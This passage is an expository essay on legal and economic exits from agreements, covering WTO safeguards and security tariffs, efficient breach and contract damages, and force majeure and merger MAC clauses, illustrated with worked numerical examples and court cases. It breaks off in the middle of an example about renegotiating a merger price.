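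Bown suggests making anti-dumping duties, the substitute for safeguards, less attractive, since governments already give up almost nothing when they use a safeguard. Governments would pay disputed anti-dumping duties into escrow and return them to the exporters if the duties were found unlawful. A small country would then receive compensation without threatening anyone, and a government would no longer gain from a slow case.

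Many governments can also raise tariffs using the room below their ceilings that Beshkar and Bond measured. Busch and Pelc argue that governments choose trade remedies (safeguards, anti-dumping duties and duties against foreign subsidies) when an import surge is large enough for them to prove injury. Raising a tariff within the ceiling requires neither proof of injury nor legal review.

### The American steel tariffs of 2002

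In March 2002 President George W. Bush imposed safeguard tariffs of up to 30 percent on many kinds of steel, for a planned three years. He exempted Canada, Mexico, Israel, Jordan and many developing countries. The EU, Japan, China and five other members challenged the tariffs at the WTO.

The United States lost before a panel in July 2003 and before the WTO's Appellate Body, its appeals court, that November. The judges found that American investigators had not properly explained how unforeseen developments had led to the rise in imports, and for some products had not shown a relevant rise at all. The investigators had also counted Canadian and Mexican steel as a source of injury, even though the tariffs exempted it. The United States lost because its own published reasons were inadequate, whereas the complaining country in 1951 had lost because it could not disprove injury.

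The EU had prepared retaliation against about $2.2 billion of American exports, including products from politically important states. The threat led Bush to lift the tariffs on 4 December 2003, 15 months early and before the retaliation began. The United States had protected its steel industry for 20 months and paid no compensation, because the remedy did not cover the period before the ruling.

Successful challenges make safeguards harder to abuse but also less useful to governments that need relief. *The commitment/flexibility tradeoff in trade agreements* attributes the safeguard clause's failure to relieve protectionist pressure partly to WTO rulings against many safeguards and partly to alternatives with looser requirements. The two causes reinforce each other, because a government that loses a safeguard case has a reason to try an anti-dumping duty next time.

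### Do exits lead to deeper commitments?

Even an overused exit may benefit a trade agreement if governments would otherwise have promised less. Kucik and Reinhardt (2008), in *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?*, tested this idea using anti-dumping laws, because a government needs such a law before it can impose anti-dumping duties. They found that states with a law were significantly more likely to join the WTO, accepted tighter limits on their tariffs and charged lower tariffs in practice.

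Comparing states with and without these laws would prove little, because a government that already plans to open its markets has good reason to adopt an anti-dumping law first. It would then have both the law and low tariffs even if the law had no effect on its tariffs. Kucik and Reinhardt found evidence of this, since states joining the WTO were more likely to adopt a law. They therefore modelled the adoption of the law together with its apparent effects, and the relationship held. Corrections of this kind depend on finding something that makes a state more likely to adopt a law but does not otherwise affect its trade policy, and such factors are rare.

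*The Politics of Trade Agreement Design* (Baccini, Dür and Elsig, 2015) examines 587 preferential trade agreements signed between 1945 and 2009. These agreements liberalise trade among a limited group of countries. The paper scores each agreement's depth on 48 items, such as rules on services, investment and patents, and counts how many of four escape provisions the agreement contains: a safeguard, anti-dumping duties, duties against subsidies, and a right to suspend tariff cuts in a balance-of-payments crisis.

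Deeper agreements had more escape provisions. Moving from the shallowest agreement to the deepest raised the estimated probability of finding all four provisions by 63 percentage points and lengthened the period for phasing in tariff cuts by about eight years. The difference was larger for non-democracies. Their shallow agreements had an average of 1.95 escape provisions, compared with 2.88 when all members were democracies, while deep agreements had about 3.6 in both groups. The proposed explanation is that voters notice tariffs, so democratic governments want less visible forms of protection in shallow and deep agreements alike.

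Agreements with more escape provisions also have more restrictions on using them, such as a reference to WTO rules or an expiry date for the safeguard. Agreements with four escape provisions were an estimated 83 percentage points more likely to have at least one such restriction than agreements with no escape provisions. This suggests that negotiators worry about escape provisions that are too easy to use, as the costly-exit theory predicts. Exporters have reason to press for the restrictions, since *The Domestic Politics of Institutional Design* finds that escape clauses benefit industries that compete with imports at the expense of those that depend on exports.

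Baccini and colleagues did not test whether ambition or exits came first. They suspect that negotiators usually settle how ambitious an agreement will be and then add exits to satisfy the losers. If so, the exits may have made the deal politically possible, or import-competing industries may have extracted them from a deal that would have gone ahead anyway. Both explanations fit the same correlation, but removing the exits would block the deal only if the first is right.

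In *Cooperation in Hard Times*, Davis and Pelc (2017) looked at how governments use exits once they have them. They studied 29 users of trade remedies between 1996 and 2011, counting the EU as one. For each type of product in each year, they recorded whether the government had opened an investigation. They measured economic trouble with an index that counted up to six kinds of crisis, including banking, currency and debt crises.

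A severe crisis only at home raised the estimated probability of an investigation by about 10 percentage points. A severe crisis only abroad raised it by about 8, apparently because countries in trouble shipped their unsold goods to healthier markets. When both happened at once, the probability was about 2 points lower than with no crisis. These estimates are for extreme cases and have wide margins of error, but the interaction between the two kinds of crisis was statistically strong.

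Davis and Pelc attribute this to self-restraint. When every country is in trouble, each government has an industry asking for help and a legal case for providing it, so one new barrier may provoke many others. Politicians also remembered the Smoot-Hawley tariff of 1930, the American law widely blamed for a trade war during the Great Depression. References to it in Congress rose sharply during the Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s and the global crisis of 2008 and 2009.

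Tariff increases of at least 15 points within the legal ceilings followed a similar pattern in 43 countries. The pattern held less well when trouble was measured by recession instead of the crisis index, because even an isolated recession at home went with fewer tariff increases. The data contain only two crises that much of the world shared, so something else about those years, such as large government spending programmes in 2009, could account for part of the restraint.

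If this explanation is right, the consequences of an exit mattered a great deal, but most of them came from outside the treaty. A safeguard or an anti-dumping duty had the same legal consequences in an isolated crisis as in a shared one, while governments expected their partners to react differently.

### When a government judges its own case

GATT Article XXI also lets a member set aside its obligations to take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain situations, including a war or other emergency in international relations. The member does not have to show a surge of imports or injury to an industry, and the article sets no time limit.

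For decades governments seldom relied on the national security exception to defend ordinary tariffs. In March 2018 the United States put tariffs of 25 percent on steel and 10 percent on aluminium, arguing that imports were weakening industries that its defence depended on. The EU, China and several others replied that the tariffs were in effect safeguards, which would entitle them to retaliate under the Agreement on Safeguards. Some retaliated at once, arguing that the agreement's grace period did not apply because imports had not surged in absolute terms. The United States answered that it had never invoked the safeguard rules.

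In December 2022, WTO panels ruled that the American tariffs broke trade rules and were not imposed during an emergency in international relations. The United States replied that only it could judge its own security. In August 2023, another panel ruled that the tariffs were not safeguards either, so China had no right to retaliate as it did.

None of these rulings became binding. Because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges, the Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019. A government that loses before a panel can still appeal, and the case then stops. The United States and China both did this in 2023. The EU, China, Japan and other members have agreed to use arbitration for appeals in disputes among themselves, but the United States has not joined them.

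Without a final ruling, governments lack the neutral confirmation that Rosendorff and Milner's model relies on. Trading partners must decide for themselves whether a tariff is a lawful escape or a breach, and the country they retaliate against will probably disagree. The United States ended its 2002 steel tariffs within a month of the appeal ruling, but it raised its 2018 steel tariffs to 50 percent in June 2025.

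In April 2025 President Donald Trump went further, declaring trade deficits a national emergency and using an emergency powers law to impose tariffs of at least 10 percent on imports from most countries. American importers and states successfully challenged the tariffs in US courts, and in February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the law did not authorise tariffs. Domestic judges provided a check that the treaty did not, as they did with the emergency suspensions of human rights that Helfer describes. The ruling left the steel tariffs in place because they rest on a different law.

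Countries still use ordinary safeguards alongside these measures. In 2018 the EU introduced one on steel, fearing that the American tariffs would divert steel to Europe, and extended it until it reached the eight-year limit in June 2026. In October 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing it with a measure outside the safeguard rules, with quotas almost half the size and a duty of 50 percent, instead of 25, on imports above them.

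## Damages as the price of breaking a contract

A firm whose contract has no escape clause can still stop performing and pay what a court orders. In the United States and other common-law countries, courts usually award expectation damages, which leave the victim as well off as performance would have.

In 1897 the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that, to a "bad man" who cares only about legal consequences, the duty to keep a contract is just a prediction that he will pay damages if he doesn't. Economists later turned this description into a recommendation. *Efficient Breach* (Klass 2014) traces the theory of efficient breach to a 1970 article by Robert Birmingham and to the 1972 textbook in which Richard Posner made it famous. A buyer who has spent money because of a promise has an obvious claim to get it back, but why the seller should also pay for profits the buyer never had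 is less obvious, and was a puzzle before the theory existed. According to the theory, only this larger sum leads a seller to break a contract when, and only when, someone else can make better use of the goods.

Shavell (1980), in *Damage Measures for Breach of Contract*, connected the idea to the incompleteness of contracts that Hart describes. If the parties could foresee everything, they would write a contract that excused the seller whenever delivery had become wasteful. Although they can't foresee everything, the right damages can lead them to behave roughly as that contract would have required.

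### Two offers for one machine

Suppose a seller has agreed to make a machine for $100. It costs $80 to make and is worth $150 to the buyer, who has already spent $10 on preparations and will pay on delivery. A third party then offers the seller $200, the full value of the machine to that party. The seller can make only one.

Suppose a seller agrees to deliver a machine for $100. The machine costs the seller $80 and is worth $150 to the buyer, so expectation damages are $50, the gap between its value to the buyer and its price. The seller would make $20 by delivering. If a third party offers $200, the seller would make 200 − 80 − 50 = $70 by breaching, so it breaches. The machine then goes to the party that values it most, and the buyer gets the same $50 gain that delivery would have brought. If the third party offers only $130, the seller would make 130 − 80 − 50 = $0 by breaching, so it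 delivers.

If the court awards only the $10 that the buyer has spent, the seller also breaches for a $130 offer, because it makes $40 (130 − 80 − 10) instead of $20. This is wasteful because the machine was worth $150 to the original buyer. Damages that are too high cause the opposite mistake. If the seller had to pay $110 in damages, it would turn down even the $200 offer.

The same $50 in damages also gives the seller the right incentive when costs rise. If a factory fire raises the cost of the machine to $140, the seller loses $40 by delivering and $50 by paying damages, so it delivers. If the cost rises to $160, it would lose $60 by delivering, so it pays damages instead of spending $160 on a machine worth $150.

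The theory does not defend every breach. A buyer who takes the machine and then refuses to pay has not moved anything to a better use. In later editions of his textbook, Posner favoured punishing parties who break a promise merely to exploit the other side's vulnerability.

### Where the mechanism fails

Expectation damages insure the buyer completely, which can lead it to spend too much before delivery. Suppose the chance of the $200 offer is one in five. For $9.50, the buyer can order fittings that make the machine worth $10 more to it but are useless without the machine. The fittings' average benefit is only $8, because one time in five the machine goes to another buyer. The buyer orders them anyway, since it will get the extra $10 either from the machine or as damages. Shavell proved that no measure of damages produces the best decisions about both breach and advance spending in every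 type of contract.

Courts may also be unable to measure the loss. A buyer who wanted the machine for a new product with no sales record might be able to prove only $20 of its $50 loss, and the seller would then breach at $130. Klass points out that the burden of proof and legal limits on recovery make awards systematically too low. The seller also has to guess the buyer's loss when it decides whether to deliver. Legal fees may use up the gain from a useful breach or deter the victim from suing.

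Another objection is that the parties can renegotiate, so the size of the damages may not matter. Suppose courts ordered specific performance, requiring the seller to deliver the machine rather than pay damages. A seller with a $200 offer would then ask the buyer for a release. The buyer would want at least $50, and the seller could pay up to $100 and still make its original $20. If they split the difference at $75, the third party gets the machine, just as it does under expectation damages.

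Bargaining can also correct damages that are too low. When damages are $10 and the third party offers $130, the buyer would pay up to $40 extra to get the machine, and the seller would accept any extra payment above $20.

| Rule | Third party offers $200 | Third party offers $130 |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation damages of $50 | Breach: seller $70, buyer $50 | Delivery: seller $20, buyer $50 |
| Damages of $10, no bargaining | Breach: seller $110, buyer $10 | Breach: seller $40, buyer $10 |
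| Damages of $10, with bargaining | Breach: seller $110, buyer $10 | Delivery for $30 extra: seller $50, buyer $20 |
| Specific performance, no bargaining | Delivery: seller $20, buyer $50 | Delivery: seller $20, buyer $50 |
| Specific performance, with bargaining | Release for $75: seller $45, buyer $75 | Delivery: seller $20, buyer $50 |

(The buyer's figures do not deduct the $10 it has already spent.)

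With bargaining, the machine ends up where it is worth most, and the rule only changes who gets the money. This is an instance of the Coase theorem, which holds that if bargaining is free, people will trade a right until it reaches whoever values it most. Expectation damages are then better only if they cost less to use than bargaining. They require someone to measure the buyer's loss, which bargaining avoids, but the buyer and seller can get a release only from each other, so they may haggle for a long time or fail to agree. Klass finds no consensus and very little data on which method costs less.

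Specific performance reduces the buyer's overspending. If the machine goes to someone else, having the fittings raises what the buyer can get for releasing it by only about $5. The buyer therefore expects the fittings to bring in $9 in all and won't pay $9.50 for them.

### Setting the price in the contract

Parties who distrust a court's estimate of damages can agree on a sum when they sign the contract. Lawyers call this sum liquidated damages. A clause fixing damages at $50 would save the buyer from proving what the machine was worth to it. But courts have scrutinised such clauses for more than five centuries. Goetz and Scott explain in *Liquidated Damages, Penalties and the Just Compensation Principle* that the sum must be a reasonable forecast of the injury that the victim could prove. If it isn't, courts treat it as a penalty and refuse to enforce it.

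This rule prevents sums so high that they would block useful breaches. But it helps least when a buyer's losses are real but hard to prove, which is when the buyer has the most reason to want the clause. It also removes one way for a new firm to gain credibility. Posner observed that a supplier without a track record could show it was reliable by agreeing to a penalty that a less reliable firm would not risk.

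A termination fee has a similar effect but is legally different. The contract gives a party the right to leave if it pays a stated sum, so leaving on those terms is not a breach. Courts generally apply the rule against penalties only to sums due on breach, though they may consider how a fee works in substance, whatever the contract calls it. With a termination fee of $50, the seller of the machine would leave for an offer of $200 but not for one of $130.

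Parties can also leave the quantity open. *Why Use Requirement Contracts?* (Rasmusen, 2016) discusses a 1955 contract in which Tampa Electric, a Florida utility, agreed to buy all the coal for two generating units from one supplier for 20 years. The utility had to take at least 225,000 tons per unit a year, at a minimum of $6.40 a ton. On six months' notice, it could cut its purchases by up to 15 percent to burn a by-product from a local customer instead.

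The sellers spent $7.5 million preparing to supply the coal, and Tampa Electric spent $3 million more on its plant than an oil-burning one would have cost. Just before the first delivery, the sellers refused to perform, arguing that the contract broke antitrust law. The Supreme Court eventually rejected that argument, but in the meantime Tampa Electric had to buy coal elsewhere for up to $8.80 a ton. On the 700,000 tons it expected to need in 1959, an extra $2.40 a ton would come to $1.68 million.

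In Rasmusen's model, if breach is easy, a buyer with uncertain needs does best to order a fixed quantity and pay damages on whatever it turns out not to want. If managers are reluctant to breach, or would have to negotiate over it for months, they end up buying goods they don't need. A contract that leaves the quantity open then works better. This is a general reason to write exits into a contract instead of relying on damages.

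### A right to the goods or to their value

Klass cites critics, including Friedmann (1989) in *The Efficient Breach Fallacy*, who argue that an efficient breach is still a wrong, which the law should not encourage. The law has no doctrine of efficient theft, for example, that would let people take a neighbour's car because they valued it more and could pay for it.

Critics also object that the wrongdoer keeps the gain. With the $200 offer, the seller makes an extra $50 by breaching while the buyer gets nothing extra. If the seller had delivered, the buyer could have resold the machine and made $100. Some want courts to order delivery, and others want courts to award the seller's gain to the buyer.

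Markovits and Schwartz (2011), in *The Myth of Efficient Breach*, call the standard theory "vacuous", because costless bargaining would lead to the same use of the goods under any remedy. They still defend expectation damages. They argue that a commercial seller typically promises either to deliver or to pay the buyer the profit that delivery would have brought, so a seller that pays has kept its promise.

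On this account, buyers would accept such a promise because it lowers the price. Suppose again that the $200 offer comes one time in five. A buyer with a right to delivery gets $75 for giving up that right when the offer comes and gains $50 otherwise, an average of $55. A seller that can pay damages instead never has to buy a release, so it can charge $95 rather than $100 and make the same average profit. The buyer then gains $55 every time, as either profit or damages. Neither party would be better off under specific performance, and with damages they avoid bargaining over a release.

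In 1881 the jurist Frederick Pollock objected that a man who orders a coat from his tailor wants the coat, not insurance against going without it. In *Must I Mean What You Think I Should Have Said?*, Shiffrin (2012) similarly argues against Markovits and Schwartz that parties who agree that the seller will deliver could easily add "or pay", but don't. She also objects that damages force the buyer to look for a substitute, when the seller had agreed to save the buyer that work.

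Markovits and Schwartz (2012), in *The Expectation Remedy Revisited*, answer that their argument covers parties who care about money and can find replacement goods on the market, as many firms can. Buyers can usually find a replacement more cheaply than sellers can, and they pay a lower price for taking on the task. Markovits and Schwartz make no claim about people for whom the promised performance is irreplaceable. They also acknowledge that specific performance gives the parties more when a court cannot verify values and costs. This limits their defence of damages considerably, because damages often fail for that reason.

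Jiménez (2022), in *Rethinking Contract Remedies*, separates the right from the remedy. A buyer can have a right to the goods even if courts have good reasons to award money when the seller violates it. If so, a seller who pays damages has still broken the agreement, whereas one who pays a termination fee has left it lawfully. The machine's seller may pay $50 either way, but many people see a large moral difference between the two.

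### How people respond to a price on breach

*Moral Judgment and Moral Heuristics in Breach of Contract* (Wilkinson-Ryan and Baron, 2009) reports three studies that used online questionnaires about hypothetical breaches. In the first, participants punished a contractor more severely for breaching to make more money than for breaching to avoid a loss, although the theory that damages are the price of breaking a contract treats the two alike. In the second, participants were less punitive when the parties settled damages before the breach rather than afterwards. In the third, they punished a deliberate breach more severely than a careless accident that caused an identical loss.

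Wilkinson-Ryan and Hoffman propose that people see breach as exploitation, because one side has kept its part of the bargain and the other takes advantage (*Breach Is for Suckers*, 2010). People also resist breaching when their own money is at stake. In Wilkinson-Ryan's *Demand for Breach*, participants made a deal with an anonymous partner and then received rising offers to break it. Many accepted before the highest offer, but 27.9 percent refused even that.

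Stating the damages in the contract weakens this resistance. Wilkinson-Ryan (2010), in *Do Liquidated Damages Encourage Breach?*, asked people for the smallest profit that would lead them to break a hypothetical contract. Some read a contract with a liquidated damages clause, while others were told only that contract law would determine the damages. Those who saw the clause were more willing to breach. Wilkinson-Ryan argues that the clause makes clear what each side expects, so a party can breach and pay the damages without betraying an understanding.

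Seligman (2019), in *Moral Diversity and Efficient Breach*, found that people were more willing to use an express right to pay a termination fee and leave a contract than to breach one, even one with a liquidated damages clause. A second experiment found the same preference for an exit option in mortgages.

Seligman uses the example of American homeowners who owed more than their houses were worth after 2008. Defaulting would often have saved them money, but Federal Reserve research found that only about 5 percent of those who could afford their payments chose to default. Moving costs and damage to their credit records may partly explain the low rate. Seligman argues that the existing rules favour firms because firms have fewer scruples about breaking contracts. He proposes requiring contracts to include an exit clause with a fee equal to expectation damages.

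The best-known field evidence on prices and obligations is *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), in which Gneezy and Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, over 20 weeks. After four weeks, six of the centres began to fine parents 10 shekels for collecting a child more than ten minutes late. Late collections roughly doubled, and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Under the theory of efficient breach, a small price deters few breaches, but it cannot lead to more of them than no price at all. One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping the staff waiting, and the fine turned lateness into a service they could buy. Ten day-care centres in one city are weak evidence of how commercial firms would behave.

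A visible price for breach therefore helps when it matches the harm and moral reluctance would otherwise keep people in a wasteful contract. A price below the harm may remove that reluctance, which was the better restraint. Depoorter, Freund and Hoeppner (2017), in *The Moral-Hazard Effect of Liquidated Damages*, also warn of moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when one does not bear the full consequences.

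Remedies may also change how people bargain. Depoorter and Tontrup, in *How Law Frames Moral Intuitions*, found that a default of specific performance affected people's moral judgments and their willingness to negotiate. This is a problem for the Coase theorem's prediction about the machine, because that prediction assumes buyers will sell a release whenever the price is high enough.

### Paying or complying in the WTO

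Trade lawyers have a similar disagreement about WTO rulings. Warren Schwartz and Alan Sykes argued in 2002 that WTO remedies work as a price, so a government may keep an unlawful trade barrier if it accepts retaliation equal to the harm. John Jackson held that governments must obey the rulings. The WTO's dispute rules partly support both views. Their cap on retaliation works much as damages do, but they also describe retaliation as temporary and rank it below full compliance.

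Maggi and Staiger (2011), in *Optimal Design of Trade Agreements in the Presence of Renegotiation*, ask whether governments should choose a liability rule or a property rule. Under a liability rule, the importing country may block imports if it pays the exporting country a set amount. Under a property rule, one country holds the right, and the other can only buy it. If the exporter has a right to free trade, for example, the importer can block imports only with the exporter's consent. The exporter's loss from protection is known in advance, but the importer's gain varies with political pressure, which no court can verify.

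The main difference from the machine example is that governments waste value when they compensate each other, because they rarely pay cash. Only two resolutions of GATT and WTO disputes had involved cash when Maggi and Staiger wrote, and the usual substitute, retaliatory tariffs, also hurts the country that imposes them.

Suppose protection costs the exporter 10 points, and each point of compensation the exporter receives costs the importer 1.2. If the importer's gain from protection is either 9 or 11, protection should ideally be allowed only when the gain is 11. A payment of 8 would achieve this, because it costs the importer 9.6. But it wastes 1.6 points to secure a joint gain of 1, so a simple ban is better. If the importer's gain is instead either 2 or 30, a payment of 2 is enough to prevent protection when the gain is 2. When the gain is 30, the payment wastes only 0.4 points to secure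 a joint gain of 20.

Maggi and Staiger prove both results more generally, with renegotiation allowed. Property rules are better when there is little uncertainty about the gains from protection, and liability rules are better when there is a lot. The best payment is less than full compensation, because a larger payment wastes more. This differs from the standard theory of efficient breach, in which the payment should equal the victim's loss.

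Maggi and Staiger think existing rules may fit their argument. The WTO bans export subsidies and import quotas outright, but lets governments raise tariffs if they compensate their partners, for example through the safeguard clause. Import-competing industries tend to put more political pressure on governments than exporters do, so flexibility is worth more for tariffs. They leave open whether trade agreements in general follow this pattern.

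In the model, when governments renegotiate a well-designed liability rule, the exporter compensates the importer for keeping its market open. Maggi and Staiger cite an early dispute in which India complained about Pakistan's discriminatory charges on jute exports. Pakistan agreed to end the discrimination, and India cut its export tax on coal in return.

Costly renegotiation makes property rules more attractive in the model, although in domestic law it is usually thought to favour liability rules. The best property rule needs no renegotiation, while a liability rule benefits from it. This difference could help explain why governments renegotiated tariffs 56 times in the 1980s but only eight times between 1995 and 1999, if Jackson is right that the system had moved towards property rules. Another possible reason is that governments had cheaper substitutes for safeguards, such as anti-dumping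 duties.

The choice of rule also affects how countries share the gains. An importing country with little bargaining power gets a poor deal when it renegotiates under a liability rule, but its weakness does not matter under a property rule that nobody renegotiates. Maggi and Staiger suggest that this is why developing countries have been wary of proposals to let WTO members buy their way out of obligations.

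## Force majeure and material adverse change clauses

A party can leave a contract for any reason if it pays damages. Many contracts also let a party leave, usually without paying, if a specified event happens. Supply and shipping contracts have force majeure clauses (from the French for "superior force"), which excuse a party when an outside event stops it from performing. Merger agreements have material adverse change (MAC) clauses, which let a buyer cancel if the business it has agreed to buy gets much worse before the deal closes. Because leaving under these clauses is usually free, the parties argue about whether the event has happened.

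### How a force majeure clause works

Suppose fire destroys the seller's factory in the machine example. Unless the general law excuses the seller, it owes the buyer $50 in expectation damages. Under a force majeure clause, it may owe nothing, but it must first establish several things.

A force majeure clause excuses a party only if the event falls within the clause and is the reason the party failed to perform. Most clauses list wars, fires, floods, strikes and government orders, and many add any other event beyond the party's reasonable control. Limbungan, a company that had agreed to ship iron ore to Malaysia, failed to supply the cargoes after a dam burst at a Brazilian mine in 2015. The English Court of Appeal ruled in 2019 that the clause in Limbungan's contract did not excuse the failure, because the company would not have supplied the cargoes even if the dam had held. Limbungan had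 to pay the shipowner nearly $20 million.

The seller must then give notice, often within days, and try to work around the problem. If it can't, the clause suspends the seller's duty to deliver for as long as the event lasts. Many contracts let one or both sides terminate if the suspension goes on for several months.

The buyer therefore bears the risk of the listed events, since it has to find another machine at its own expense. The seller still bears the risk that its costs will rise, and the buyer still bears the risk that it will no longer want the machine. Putting the risk of the listed events on the buyer makes sense for a war, which the seller can't prevent, but less sense for a fire, because a seller that owes nothing after a fire has less reason to install sprinklers. Requiring the event to be beyond the seller's control partly solves this problem.

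### Dollars or euros

It can be unclear how much a party must accept to meet its duty to work around an event. In 2016 the shipowner MUR agreed to carry bauxite from Guinea to Ukraine for RTI, which would pay in US dollars. In April 2018 the United States imposed sanctions on RTI's parent company, and MUR stopped providing ships because banks were likely to delay RTI's dollar payments. RTI offered to pay in euros and cover any conversion costs, but MUR refused.

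The force majeure clause in MUR's contract applied only if the affected party could not overcome the event with reasonable endeavours. The arbitrators thought that MUR could have overcome it by accepting euros, at no loss to itself. Two more courts heard the case and disagreed with each other before the UK Supreme Court ruled unanimously for MUR in May 2024. The court held that a party must make reasonable efforts to carry out the contract as written, but need not accept something different unless the contract clearly obliges it to.

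The court put weight on certainty. Under RTI's reading, a party would have to work out in the middle of a crisis whether a substitute was close enough to the original and whether accepting it would cause the party harm. Under MUR's reading, the party only has to read the contract. The disadvantage is that a party can reject a harmless solution because it wants to leave the contract for other reasons. The parties can prevent this only if they foresee the problem.

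### Tariffs and Gulf gas

In April 2025 Howmet Aerospace, which makes aircraft parts, told customers that the emergency behind President Trump's new tariffs was a force majeure event and that it might stop shipping affected parts. A tariff makes a part more expensive but doesn't prevent its delivery. English and American courts generally don't excuse a supplier because of higher costs unless the clause covers them, so the supplier needs a clause that mentions tariffs or covers government acts that hinder performance without preventing it. Even a doubtful declaration may persuade a customer to share the cost if its assembly line would otherwise sit idle.

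Qatar's failure to deliver liquefied natural gas (LNG) in 2026 is easier to attribute to an outside event. The National's *Qatar extends LNG force majeure as Hormuz disruption threatens winter supply* (2026) reported that an attack in March damaged the Ras Laffan export plant. The war between the United States and Iran also closed the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Gulf. MarineLink's *Qatar Extends LNG Force Majeure to Edison, Some Asian Clients* (2026) reported that Qatar had exported 18 cargoes by the end of August, compared with 509 in the same period of 2025.

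The state producer, QatarEnergy, first gave notice to the Italian utility Edison in April. In September it extended the suspension to the beginning of December for Edison and into November for customers in Bangladesh and Pakistan. On 5 December its head announced another extension, according to Kommersant's *Катар предупредил о продлении ограничений на поставки СПГ* (2026). Repeated short extensions are hard on customers. A utility that signs a long contract for replacement gas may have to pay for both supplies when Qatar resumes deliveries, while one that buys month by month pays the market price. A right to terminate after a fixed period would let the utility choose whether to keep the Qatari contract.

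Buyers who want to challenge QatarEnergy would probably do better to argue about its efforts than about the war. Neighbouring exporters have secretly shipped some oil out, though a court might not consider it reasonable to send a gas tanker through a closed strait. In July QatarEnergy was leasing out tankers (Offshore Engineer, *QatarEnergy Prolongs LNG Force Majeure, Charters Out Tankers*, 2026), which limits its own losses but not its customers'. In October it signed a deal that made it the largest buyer of American LNG (Gnana, *QatarEnergy turns to US LNG with Woodside deal*, 2026). Whether it owes any of that gas to its existing customers depends on their contracts. If a contract calls for gas from Ras Laffan, supplying American gas would be a different performance, and the reasoning in MUR's case suggests that reasonable efforts do not include it. If the contract calls only for LNG,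 the buyer has a much better argument.

### What a merger clause covers

A large merger may take months to close because shareholders and regulators have to approve it. A MAC clause covers that period. Its general trigger might be any event that has, or could reasonably be expected to have, a material adverse effect on the target company's business, finances or results. Carve-outs then exclude certain causes, which the law firm Benesch describes as usually being changes in political, business, economic or market conditions. These changes still count if they affect the target disproportionately.

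Suppose a recession cuts profits across an industry by 30 percent. If the target's profits fall by 35 percent, the buyer must almost certainly complete the deal. If they fall by 80 percent, the buyer can argue that the target suffered disproportionately. Under many clauses, only the excess over the industry's decline, here 50 percentage points, then counts in deciding whether the harm is material.

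*The Economics of Deal Risk* (Miller, 2009) sorts the risks in a merger into four groups. The seller normally keeps the ordinary risks of its own business, such as losing a big customer to a competitor. The buyer takes on risks that affect the whole economy or industry, the risk that the merger announcement drives away staff or customers, and the risk that the target misses a profit forecast. The buyer can still use the cause of a missed forecast to claim a material adverse change.

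| What goes wrong | Force majeure clause in a supply contract | MAC clause in a merger |
|---|---|---|
| A war or natural disaster | The buyer goes without the goods, and the seller owes no damages | The buyer must usually close, unless the target suffers disproportionately |
| A general rise in costs or fall in demand | Each side bears its own losses | The buyer must usually close, with the same exception |
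| Trouble within the seller's business | The seller owes damages | The buyer may cancel if the harm is severe and lasting |

### Why sellers agree to it

Gilson and Schwartz (2005) argue in *Understanding Macs* that a buyer's right to cancel for free is useful to both parties because it keeps the seller investing in the business until closing. Sellers might otherwise be expected to resist giving buyers such a valuable right.

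Suppose an owner agrees to sell a company for $1,000 million. The company is worth $1,100 million to the buyer and $950 million to the owner. Several key engineers may leave before closing, which would reduce both values by $250 million. The owner could persuade them to stay, but would pay $5 million to avoid the effort. If the sale is certain to go through at the agreed price, the owner has no financial reason to persuade them. If the buyer can cancel, the owner may end up with a company worth $700 million, and so will work hard to keep the engineers.

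A MAC clause depends on what happens to the business, which is easier to see than how hard the owner tried. Merger agreements also contain promises to run the business normally, and the buyer could make the owner promise to retain staff. But the buyer can't list everything a good manager would do, or prove in court that the owner made only a half-hearted attempt.

The same reasoning explains the carve-outs. The owner cannot prevent a stock market crash, so making the owner bear that risk would not improve the company. It would also let a buyer who regretted the deal use the crash to escape. Gilson and Schwartz argue that carve-outs became common because changes in modern deals had made outside shocks more dangerous. Preliminary results from their study of merger contracts fit this account.

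### How bad is bad enough

Most of the leading cases come from Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. In January 2001 the chicken producer Tyson agreed to buy IBP, the largest American beef processor. IBP's first-quarter earnings then fell 64 percent from a year earlier, and one of its subsidiaries had accounting problems. Tyson backed out, citing the MAC clause among other reasons.

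The Delaware Court of Chancery, applying New York law, ordered Tyson to complete the purchase. The court reasoned that a buyer acquiring a company for the long term should care about its earning power over years rather than months, so one bad quarter was not enough. The buyer had to prove that an event unknown to it at signing substantially threatened the target's overall earnings potential for a significant time.

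A Delaware court first found that a buyer had met this standard in October 2018. The German healthcare group Fresenius had agreed in April 2017 to buy Akorn, an American maker of generic drugs, for $34 a share. In each of the next four quarters, Akorn's revenue was 27 to 34 percent lower than a year earlier, and its operating income was at least 84 percent lower. Its earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation fell by 55 percent in 2017.

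New competitors for Akorn's main products and the loss of an important contract caused most of the decline, and the court saw no sign that it would end soon. The court treated these causes as risks of Akorn's own business, and found that even if they had been industry risks, Akorn had suffered disproportionately. It also found serious problems with the reliability of Akorn's laboratory data, and that fixing them would reduce the company's value by about 21 percent. Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the decision that December.

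Buyers invoked MAC clauses again during the COVID-19 pandemic. In AB Stable, a Chinese-owned seller had agreed in 2019 to sell 15 American luxury hotels for $5.8 billion. The MAC clause excluded "natural disasters or calamities" but did not mention pandemics. In November 2020 the Court of Chancery decided that a pandemic was a calamity, so the buyer could not rely on the clause. The buyer could still leave the deal because the seller had broken its promise to run the business in the ordinary way, by closing two hotels and drastically cutting back the others without asking for the buyer's consent.

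This outcome fits poorly with Gilson and Schwartz's account of how merger terms improve a seller's conduct. Cutting staff in an empty hotel may be good management, but the seller lost the deal by doing it. The seller could have asked for the buyer's consent, though, which the buyer could not have unreasonably refused.

In March 2020, a private equity firm agreed to pay $550 million for DecoPac, which sells cake decorations to supermarkets. Sales plunged within weeks and then began to recover. In Snow Phipps, decided in April 2021, the court found that the drop was too brief to count as a material adverse change and that it came from government lockdown orders, which the clause excluded. DecoPac had not suffered disproportionately either. The court ordered the buyer to complete the purchase even though its loan had fallen through, because its own conduct had contributed to that.

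### Reopening the price

A buyer with a weak case can still use a MAC clause to get a discount. Suppose the engineers in the example do leave, so that the company is worth $850 million to the buyer and $700 million to the owner. A trial would cost each side $10 million, and the buyer has a one-in-five chance of winning the right to cancel.

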